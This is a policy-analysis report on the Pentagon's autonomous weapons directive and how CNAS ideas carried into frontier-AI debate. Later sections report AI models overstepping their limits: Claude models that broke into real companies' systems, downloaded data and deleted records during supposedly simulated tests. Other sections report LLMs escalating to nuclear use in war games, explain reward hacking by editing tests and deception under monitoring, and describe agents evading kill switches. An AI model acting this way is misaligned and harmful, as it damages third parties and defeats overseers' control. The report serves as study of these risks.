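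The language on testing is softer than before, but also more realistic. No test programme can ensure that a complex weapon will never fail, as Scharre had argued in his research. A new sentence in the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The directive gives no figure for these levels. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

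Testers must now also verify that any AI in a weapon is robust, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. Once the weapon is in use, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more tests. These rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through fast routes with little central oversight.

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how the system works and how its makers developed it. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles apply only to weapons that use AI, and a weapon can be autonomous without AI. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) also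 distinguished autonomy from AI, but expected AI to play a growing role.

The revision also changed the waiver clause, though this has attracted less notice. The 2012 text let the deputy secretary waive everything except the legal review. The 2023 clause covers all the requirements for the senior review, without that exception. The change probably has little practical effect, because a separate section still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy.

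### What the directive leaves out

Like the 2012 version, the 2023 directive excludes cyber weapons and mines. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion probably covers much of the software that suggests targets to staff, such as the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system.

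The directive also does not cover early research. Engineers can build prototypes and try them in field experiments without senior approval until formal development begins. For a large programme, that happens at a stage the Pentagon calls Milestone B, and for others it happens after a preliminary design review. According to Breaking Defense, the most advanced American projects, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still at this experimental stage in early 2023. But a prototype that troops use in real operations counts as fielded, so it needs the second review even if it is called an experiment.

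The policy binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, or to police and border forces. It also does not ban any kind of weapon, including weapons that target people.

### An illustration: a loitering anti-radar weapon

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a company wants to sell the US military a small munition with one warhead. It circles over an area of 50 by 50 kilometres for up to two hours, listens for enemy air defence radars and dives into the first one it recognises, without anyone approving the target.

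The programme office first classifies the weapon. It is autonomous because the operator chooses an area and a type of radar, not a specific target group. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator picked out one radar battery and the crew's tactics made it likely that the munition would detect nothing else. A munition that its makers intend to work both ways does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. That rule depends heavily on the word "intend", however. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the military has fielded some weapons that could act autonomously as semi-autonomous ones, based on doctrine alone.

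The office then uses the flowchart to check the other exemptions. The munition is an offensive weapon, so it does not qualify under the exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles. Its makers might claim that it defends friendly drones by destroying the radars that guide missiles towards them. Even if the reviewers accepted this, the exemption requires that an operator be able to call off each attack, which is impossible if the munition flies out of radio contact. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, so a version that only jammed radars would qualify, but one with an explosive warhead would not.

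If the office is still unsure, it can ask the new Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, an advisory body with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group would presumably confirm that the munition needs the senior review, and the application would go to the under secretary for policy.

The three approvers must verify seven points before development and seven before fielding. The two lists overlap but are not identical. The examples in this table are also invented.

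| Subject | What the makers might bring before development | What they might bring before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Planning software that makes a commander set the area, flight time and types of radar | Exercises in which crews set those limits properly |
| Time and area | A design that ditches the munition when either limit is reached | Flight tests in which it ditches as planned |
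| Risk to non-targets | Rules to avoid civilian radars and the people near them | Trials with air traffic and weather radars in the area |
| Safety and hacking | Safeguards against tampering and faults | Working safeguards, and a plan to monitor the munition in service |
| Testing | A plan that includes decoys and jamming | Results, and a demonstration of quick reprogramming |
| Crews and controls | An outline of how crews will use it | Training courses, and controls that crews readily understand |
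| AI principles, if it uses AI | A plan to comply | Evidence of compliance |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The test results would probably be the hardest to judge. Suppose the munition meets a civilian radar in 300 realistic trials and never attacks it. The testers can then be 95 per cent confident that it would attack such a radar less than 1 per cent of the time. If 200 munitions each met one in a war, a 1 per cent rate would mean two attacks on average. The directive does not specify an "acceptable" rate, so the approvers would have to weigh that risk against the value of destroying the enemy's air defences.

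If the munition passes, a later change, such as adding ships' radars to its list of targets, might take it outside the original approval, and both reviews would then start again. In an urgent case, any one of the approvers could ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews.

### Did CNAS research shape the revision?

The directive's central aim, to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", was already in the 2012 text. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the phrase within days of that text's release. Scharre's 2016 report on operational risk makes a similar argument and quotes the phrase from the 2012 text, so on this point the idea passed from the Pentagon to CNAS.

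Public evidence does not link any change made in 2023 to a CNAS publication. The directive cites other Pentagon documents. Scharre had every reason to mention CNAS research if it had played a part, but his commentary attributes changes to new technology, reorganisation and the need for clearer procedures.

The definition of a specific target group is the most likely case of influence. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz had distinguished weapons sent against a particular radar, such as the HARM missile, from weapons sent to find any radar of a given kind, such as the Harpy munition. The 2023 definition makes the same distinction, and Horowitz ran the office that guided the revision. But according to Scharre, the old term had confused people in the department for years, so officials had their own reason to define it. A draft or the testimony of someone involved could settle whether the 2015 work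 influenced the definition.

The new limit on area is a weaker case. The 2016 report listed geographic reach as a factor in damage potential, but the 2012 directive already limited the duration of an engagement, and a limit on area was an obvious next step. The rules on monitoring weapons after fielding are also a weaker case, because people who work with machine learning already know that it can fail when conditions change.

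One change goes against the CNAS research. Scharre and Horowitz had argued in 2015 that supervision still limits the damage from a missile defence system because its crew is on the same ship or base and can physically disable it. The 2023 text no longer requires anyone to be there, even though Horowitz was in the office responsible for the directive. He may have changed his mind, or the armed services may have wanted to spread their defences over wider areas and won the argument.

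### Clarification, green light or missed opportunity

In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to have a common understanding of the policy. His description fits the definitions and the flowchart but understates the new exemptions, which allow the services to field some supervised weapons that would previously have needed approval from three senior officials.

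Scharre thought the revision's main achievement was practical. The old directive required a review without explaining how to begin one or whom to ask, and he told Breaking Defense that the new one was "putting in place the mechanics". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, agreed that the revision mostly added clarity. Kahn wrote that some leaders in the department had treated the old review as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. Neither was a detached observer, since Scharre had led the drafting of the original directive and Kahn had worked with Horowitz on the automation bias experiments.

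Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association instead concluded from the same facts that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would now know which criteria they had to satisfy. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons.

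Klare's reading is compatible with Scharre's, because a procedure that people can follow makes it easier to get a weapon approved. It may also make weapons safer. An officer who can't understand the rules might abandon a project, but might also wrongly decide that the rules don't apply to it. The flowchart and the written record make that error less likely. Whether the revision leads to more autonomous weapons, or only to better-tested ones, depends on how often the approvers reject a weapon, and there is no public record of their decisions.

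Human Rights Watch found the directive inadequate for a more basic reason. It wanted a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on all autonomous weapons that target people. More than 70 countries saw a need for a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. Better procedures could not meet the demand for prohibitions, because the directive allows any weapon that passes the review. The United States opposed negotiating a treaty and preferred voluntary commitments, though its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct had won little support.

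The organisation also objected to changes in wording, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered several of these objections at a briefing for campaigners on January 30, 2023. One objection was that "shall" had become "will" throughout the text, which might suggest a weaker obligation. The official replied that the department's style guide required the change, and the guide does tell writers not to use "shall".

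Another objection concerned the word "control". The 2012 text warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the new one refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The official said that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The passage still describes hacking, so the change makes little difference to the rules for engineers. But American diplomats had repeatedly opposed the word in the international talks, so Human Rights Watch had reason to think that removing it was more than an editorial change.

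The third dispute was over "unintended engagement". The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the policy would now ignore unintended harm to bystanders when a weapon hits the right target. The official said the aim had been to broaden the definition. The new definition partly supports the official, because it still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The first review also has a new requirement to account for risks to non-targets.

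Kahn criticised Human Rights Watch for calling the 2012 directive "the world's first moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. The directive did not prohibit their development or use, and like all Pentagon directives, it had an expiry date. Human Rights Watch's 2023 analysis does not repeat the claim, and explains the ten-year expiry rule in a footnote.

Its complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been "required to undergo" the senior review. The Congressional Research Service reported that year that no weapon was known to have gone through it, but it inferred this partly from the fact that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. When campaigners asked again at the 2023 briefing, the official declined to comment on individual systems. This may mean that reviews had begun, but it could also be ordinary caution.

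### The directive in 2026

The 2023 text was still current on March 26, 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its short guide to the policy. On June 5, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The new text must, among other things, ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). CSIS observed that the memorandum put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, though the ten-year rule had already set an outer limit.

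The order came as the Pentagon was in dispute with the AI company Anthropic over issues including the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and it made an obscure directive politically prominent. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to an argument in Washington about the military use of AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that senators were advancing their own rules.

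Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) published part of the letter, in which he warns that an ally might restrict American access to its bases after a friendly-fire or civilian accident. An enemy would then also have a political reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, through the "behavioural hacking" that Scharre described in 2016.

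The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan. No report of a new text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The directive could have changed without public notice, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a change within 30 days but not to announce it publicly.

Congress has made the review somewhat less secret to its own members. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three laws passed since the revision. Besides the notice of changes, the department must send the defence committees a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. These laws have not produced a public count of reviews. As of March, senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was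 developing such weapons, and DefenseScoop wrote in June that the department had been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process had covered.

More is publicly known about one programme the review depends on, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan for putting the ethical principles into practice. Weapons with AI must comply with it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for the work, and the plan's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The three approvers can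 still refuse a weapon that falls short of the principles, but they have less help in working out what compliance means than was expected when the directive was revised in 2023.

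## Ideas that passed into the debate on frontier models after 2022

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew public attention to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Private companies build these models, and most users are civilians. Yet people worried about them were soon discussing races, accidents, hotlines and loss of control, as CNAS authors had for years when writing about weapons.

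An idea carried over if later work cites the CNAS source or shares its authors. Similar wording does not prove influence, because an idea can also recur when other people reach it independently. Even a citation is weak evidence of influence, since authors often cite works that only confirm what they already think. It therefore also matters what the later work took from CNAS, and whether the same thing was easy to find elsewhere.

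### Confidence-building measures

The clearest case of carry-over, by both citation and authorship, is *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues in August 2023. The paper reports the results of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Two of its authors, Michael Depp and Bill Drexel, worked at CNAS, and others came from Anthropic, Microsoft and several research centres. It quotes Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement and takes its definitions of accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict from an article that Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the same year.

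The workshop was about foundation models, which learn from vast amounts of data and can do many different tasks. The most capable are called frontier models. The participants worried that such models might convincingly fake a leader's orders, help someone build an unconventional weapon, or insert errors into a summary of military intelligence. They proposed seven measures.

| Measure | Use with foundation models | Nearest military counterpart | Main weakness |
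|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Governments ask who, or what, caused an incident | Direct lines between nuclear rivals | The other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Companies and governments pool reports of failures | The proposed autonomous incidents agreement | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident |
| Model and system cards | Developers publish a model's uses, limits and test results | Openness about how a military tests and approves weapons | Outsiders can seldom check them |
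| Content provenance and watermarks | Records or hidden signals show that AI made an image or text | Markings on autonomous vehicles | Forgers can remove or fake them |
| Joint red teaming | Several parties search a model for dangerous behaviour | NATO's Locked Shields cyber exercise | Rivals may not trust each other enough |
| Table-top exercises | Officials rehearse their response to an AI accident | Crisis games between militaries | Hard to organise when trust is low |
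| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Companies share tests and examples of requests a model should refuse | Exchanges of data on troop movements in Europe | Some of the information is under export control |

Some of these tools came from outside the military research. System cards grew out of "model cards", which machine learning researchers proposed in 2019, and engineers developed watermarks to expose fake images and text. The White House had obtained promises on watermarks from AI companies before the paper came out. The main idea that carried over from CNAS was using such tools to keep peace between states.

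The idea of incident sharing also changed. Horowitz and Scharre's agreement was meant to govern encounters between armed vehicles, while the workshop participants wanted a database of security incidents caused by foundation models, perhaps with a focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Such a database could help engineers prevent further failures, but it would do little to help two governments during a crisis. Companies reporting to it might also have to disclose trade secrets or users' data, a problem the original proposal avoided.

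The workshop's measures, like the military ones they drew on, also depended on the other side's willingness to cooperate. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One researcher quoted in the paper thought that Chinese officers were more concerned with avoiding blame for a mistake than with preventing escalation. A hotline for AI incidents would have the same problem, even if its users could quickly establish that software was at fault.

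Shoker and colleagues point out that research on making models safer is largely separate from research on making them more capable. A company can therefore publish a safety test without helping a competitor much, but a navy that explains how it tests a missile may reveal how well the missile works.

Four of the same researchers developed this point in the Lawfare article *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024). They compared sharing test results with Cold War exchanges of military data. Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches even after it invaded Ukraine, which gave American officials some reassurance. The researchers also argued that disclosing a model's known flaws in advance could make a later claim of malfunction more believable.

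Suppose country A tells country B that A's targeting software sometimes mistakes fishing boats for warships. If the software then fires on a fishing boat, B has some reason to accept that nobody ordered the attack. But A could also use the disclosure as an excuse for attacking a fishing boat on purpose, and B could learn from it how to fool the software. The proposal therefore works better for flaws that A will soon fix than for those it cannot fix.

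Unofficial talks have continued too. Shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, three American experts travelled to China to discuss AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that employs one of them. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 list included such talks, but academics were already holding them by then, so the recent talks are weak evidence of CNAS influence.

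### Racing between AI companies

The argument that competitors skimp on safety was made earlier outside CNAS. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled it in 2013, four years before CNAS authors began to write much about rivalry in AI. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI works safely equals the safety level it chose.

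Suppose two equally capable teams know each other's strength, and each gains 1 point if it wins safely and nothing otherwise. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.45 points. A team that cuts its level to 0.8 is certain to win and expects 0.8 points. Its rival then does better by cutting to 0.7, and they keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

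In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for confidence-building measures, because openness about how powerful a new AI system is could speed up a race. Openness about safety testing is less likely to do so, which is another reason to keep the two kinds of information separate.

The "teams" in this model could be companies as easily as states, so the argument could be made about companies without Scharre's work on militaries. Scharre's own examples of competition leading to accidents came from business.

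*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, discusses military and corporate AI races side by side. The military part covers autonomous weapons and automated retaliation, much as the CNAS research did. The corporate part relies on commercial disasters such as the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank that Ford rushed to develop in response to foreign competition. Any CNAS influence is more likely to be in the military part, because many business cases were available for the corporate part.

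By 2026 people inside the companies were making the argument themselves. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position with the same game theory that applies to two militaries tempted to field untested weapons. It also gave the usual objection, that an American slowdown would let China take the lead.

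The request does not quite fit a prisoner's dilemma, however. In that game, proof that a rival has slowed down gives nobody a reason to do the same. Tools for checking on rivals are useful by themselves only if companies would prefer to go slowly as long as everyone else did. Otherwise, the tools must be combined with penalties for cheating. The signatories may sincerely prefer to go slowly if others do, but they risk little by saying so before anyone has the power to slow them down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported criticism from Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

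Others wanted more than the option to slow down. An essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) called on the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One of the 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is that national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on ways to verify compliance. This closely resembles the common testing standards and joint safety research that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021, but neither idea is unusual enough to trace to its source.

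The new version of the argument has also revived old disagreements. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson deny in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the United States and China are in a race, and add that it would not be worth running. The research organisation RAND concludes from a model that countries will have reasons to speed up work on artificial general intelligence until a shared understanding of the dangers allows them to coordinate. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable.

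That collection is also a documented link with the older research, because Horowitz directs Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that commissioned it with RAND. CNAS has also kept working on the subject. CNAS (2026) examined how AI companies' commercial strategies could raise or lower the demand for safety, and *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) considered how artificial general intelligence might affect competition between the United States and China. The older research and the newer debate therefore share some people and one institution. But the central argument about companies was made elsewhere before CNAS authors took it up, so it is better described as a recurrence of the older idea.

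### Accidents in complex systems

In June 2024 CNAS published *Catalyzing Crisis*, by Caleb Withers and Bill Drexel, who had taken part in the OpenAI workshop. The report groups the risks of an AI catastrophe under four headings: new capabilities, technical failures of safety, the use of AI in complex systems, and the conditions in which people develop it. Perrow's theory of accidents matters most under the third heading, and the fourth includes the pressure to hurry.

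Under Perrow's theory, even a fairly ordinary model could contribute to a disaster if engineers connected it to a power grid or a financial market, where one fault can quickly cause another. Public debate tends to concentrate instead on what the most powerful model could do if somebody misused it or if it pursued its own ends. A widely used model also resembles a fleet of identical weapons, because one flaw can simultaneously affect every company that builds on it.

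CNAS carried this idea from its work on weapons to its work on frontier models. CNAS's influence on others is harder to show, since Perrow's book has been in print since 1984 and other writers on AI could consult it directly. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, devote a section of their overview to accidents in organisations and discuss the same research.

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are a good test of the theory. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, someone had set up the tests incorrectly and left the models connected to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Neither fault would have been enough alone, because a model without a connection could not have reached anyone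 and one that took the evidence seriously should have stopped.

This looks like a normal accident, a combination of small faults that nobody planned for. But it also supports the rival explanation in *Machine Failing*, that most accidents come from known problems that nobody fixed. Checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet is an ordinary precaution, and four incidents suggest the problem was more than a coincidence.

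### Danzig's reporting systems and the new laws

Danzig called for "agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms, and treaties" in the summary published by CNAS (2018). In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reporting, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and members of Congress have proposed a federal requirement.

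| Proposal or law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig, 2018 | Countries that develop dangerous technologies | Each other | None proposed |
| OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, 2023 | Companies and governments | A shared database or trusted third party | None proposed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
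| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours |
| Proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The Commerce Department | Seven days |

The federal bill would also require the department to notify Congress of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on its own formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly.

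No documented link connects either state law to Danzig. California had a nearer source in an expert report commissioned by its governor. That report recommended in June 2025 that the state collect reports of AI failures, and it cited other industries' experience. Airlines, hospitals and computer security teams have exchanged failure reports for decades, so anyone drafting an AI safety law would probably have thought of the idea without reading a CNAS report.

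The laws also address only part of Danzig's problem, because he wanted rival countries to warn each other. A report to a California state office may help the state prevent the next accident, but the state doesn't have to share it with China. Chinese developers that do no business in California don't have to report to the state at all. Of the proposals in the table, the workshop's database comes closest to what Danzig wanted, because governments could take part.

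### Two meanings of loss of control

Danzig predicted that the national security establishment would lose control of its creations. He meant "lose control" in the broad CNAS sense, which includes even accidents that people can stop afterwards. In the debate on frontier models, "loss of control" usually means a loss that people have no ready way to reverse.

The Patriot shootdowns were losses of control in the older sense, because the system did not behave as its operators intended, but not in the newer sense, because commanders could take away the batteries' authority to fire, and did. The break-ins by Claude models were also losses of control only in the older sense, since Anthropic could end its tests. An AI that nobody could shut down would count in both senses.

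The newer meaning of "loss of control" has reached legislation. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found the term in California's SB 53, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but found no shared understanding of what it covers. Under the California law, a loss of control is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. If a model malfunctioned and hurt someone, and engineers switched it off a minute later, a company using the older meaning might report the incident, while one using the newer meaning might not, because its engineers were still able to stop the model.

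A definition from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) combines parts of both. It applies when a model departs from its authorised limits so far that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* divides the problem into levels, the most serious being large-scale harm that corrective measures cannot stop. Such a scale could include both the Patriot and an unstoppable AI at different levels, which would be more useful to officials than arguing about which one counts as loss of control.

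CNAS itself now uses the newer meaning. *Sovereign Agents*, published in autumn 2026, argues that AI agents may soon be able to operate indefinitely outside human control, with nobody able to shut them down. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) summarised the concern as agents "that never stop", rather than agents that go wrong during a particular task.

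The people involved are a modest link to the older work. According to a blog post written by an AI, *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers wrote the report. The same three had written CNAS's advice to the US government on AI agents that March, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), in which they thank Scharre for feedback. Withers had also co-written *Catalyzing Crisis*.

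But Hayum came to the subject through AI safety rather than military accidents. According to CNAS's *Ben Hayum*, he studied AI security and interpretability as a doctoral student and founded a student group on AI safety in Wisconsin. The newer meaning was common in AI safety research long before CNAS adopted it, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Scharre cited in a footnote in 2016, had already popularised the underlying fear. The most likely explanation is therefore that the AI safety community influenced CNAS here, and that the match with Danzig's phrase is a coincidence.

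### Language models in simulated crises

The CNAS research on nuclear crises was mostly about programs that follow fixed rules, but language models can now play the part of a leader. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, which describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Their makers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones.

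The models played 21 games against each other, in scenarios that included disputes over borders, scarce resources and the survival of a regime. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The games lasted 329 turns in total, or about 16 each, and the models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices.

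At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, however badly it was losing, and threats more often provoked a stronger response than a retreat. In 18 games (86 per cent), some action went further than the model had intended.

The result most relevant to the older research is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had argued that a lack of time would push human leaders towards drastic choices. The experiment suggests that handing the decision to a machine, which can think in seconds, does not necessarily remove that pressure, because a model that predicts that it will lose at the deadline may also strike first.

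The unintended actions also fit the earlier fears, because an opponent may mistake them for deliberate attacks. The models had none of the notifications or hotlines that Horowitz and Scharre had suggested for such cases.

The 95 per cent figure should not be read as a forecast. The models had complete authority over nuclear weapons, which no government is known to have offered them, and using the weapons had no real consequences. They may have treated the crises as fiction and avoided surrender because it would make a dull story. The games also had no human players for comparison, and people in war games sometimes use nuclear weapons too. With three models and 21 games, one unusual model could have a large effect on the results. However, an earlier experiment supports the general finding. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo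 Rivera and colleagues, tested five older models and found that all of them tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict.

These experiments are closer to a recurrence of CNAS's ideas than to a carry-over. Payne tests ideas from Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and Robert Jervis, who wrote about threats, escalation and misperception during the Cold War. CNAS authors relied on the same tradition, including Jervis's security dilemma, so the two bodies of work would resemble each other even if neither had influenced the other.

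Evidence from a real war has so far been less alarming. Shoker and colleagues observed in 2024 that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not seem to have provoked more escalation than remotely piloted drones had. But both armies were already fighting at full intensity, so an autonomous drone that hits one more tank changes little. CNAS researchers worried most about a crisis between nuclear powers not yet at war, when the first shot might start one.

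## Ideas that did not carry over after 2022

The CNAS ideas that reappeared in the debate on frontier models were general ones about rivalry, accidents and mistrust. The detailed methods mostly remained limited to weapons, because they depend on facts that nobody has about a general-purpose model. An officer assessing a missile can look up its range, warhead and type of target, but a frontier model has no such limits until someone gives it a job and connects it to other systems.

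### A software agent in the 2016 model

In 2016 Scharre estimated a weapon's damage potential from its task, armament, speed and reach, and from the time people need to correct it. One can assess a software agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps, by similar factors. For example, a company might tell an agent to repair its billing software and give it access to the code, an email account and a cloud computing account.

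| Question in the 2016 model | Loitering anti-radar munition | Billing agent | Does the question still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is its task? | Destroy one enemy radar | Repair the software by whatever steps it chooses | Partly, because nobody knows the steps in advance |
| How much ammunition does it have? | One warhead | No fixed amount, since it can repeat a command or an email | No |
| How far can it reach? | A set area for a set time | Every system its passwords open, and any others it gets into | Only if the network is sealed |
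| How fast does it act? | One attack per flight | Perhaps hundreds of commands an hour | Yes |
| How long until someone corrects it? | Until the flight ends | Until someone reads the logs and stops it | Yes |
| How many identical copies are in use? | The munitions in the air | Every running copy of the model, at every customer | Yes, but only the developer may know the number |

The model's treatment of ammunition and reach does not carry over to agents, because an agent can gain new means of doing damage as it works, while a munition can't pick up a second warhead in flight. Suppose every account an agent enters contains the passwords to two more, and it gets through four rounds before anyone notices. It would then have access to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 accounts. If each account held only half a password on average, the total would be about two. The number of accounts exposed depends on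 how carefully other people store their passwords, which the agent's owner can't look up.

The company can make the questions answerable again by restricting the agent. Scharre observed that a self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than in crowded streets. For an agent, the equivalent of a closed track is a sealed network with few passwords and a time limit. One of the AI principles in the Department of Defense directive likewise requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. A company can restrict one agent this way, but a developer with millions of customers can't do the same for all of them. The 2016 model therefore still works for many particular uses of a frontier model, but not for the frontier model itself.

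### Unintended goals and deception

Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do". The causes of failure he described included software bugs, badly interacting parts, confusing controls, unfamiliar surroundings and hacking. In each case, either the instructions are wrong for the situation or someone has tampered with the machine. Neural networks were a partial exception because nobody writes their rules, but Scharre worried that they would misidentify their inputs.

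Researchers who study frontier models also worry about what a model is trying to achieve. Developers don't write a model's goals into its code. They reward some outputs during training and infer from the model's behaviour what it has learned. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its software passes a set of tests. The model might learn to write good software, or it might learn to make the tests pass by any means, including changing them. Both habits earn the same reward while the tests are locked, so the developer can't tell which one the model has learned until it can edit the tests. A deceptive model goes further, behaving well when it detects that someone is checking and differently when it does not.

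The 2016 report's account of failure includes neither problem, partly because the report was deliberately limited to weapons that armed forces might soon buy.

### What Anthropic's models did

The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how much the older account can explain. In each misconfigured exercise, a Claude model had to find hidden text on a fictional company's computer and was told it had no internet access. The seven runs involved four models, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

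Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether it had reached the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica, and broke into outside accounts. It stopped when it discovered its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

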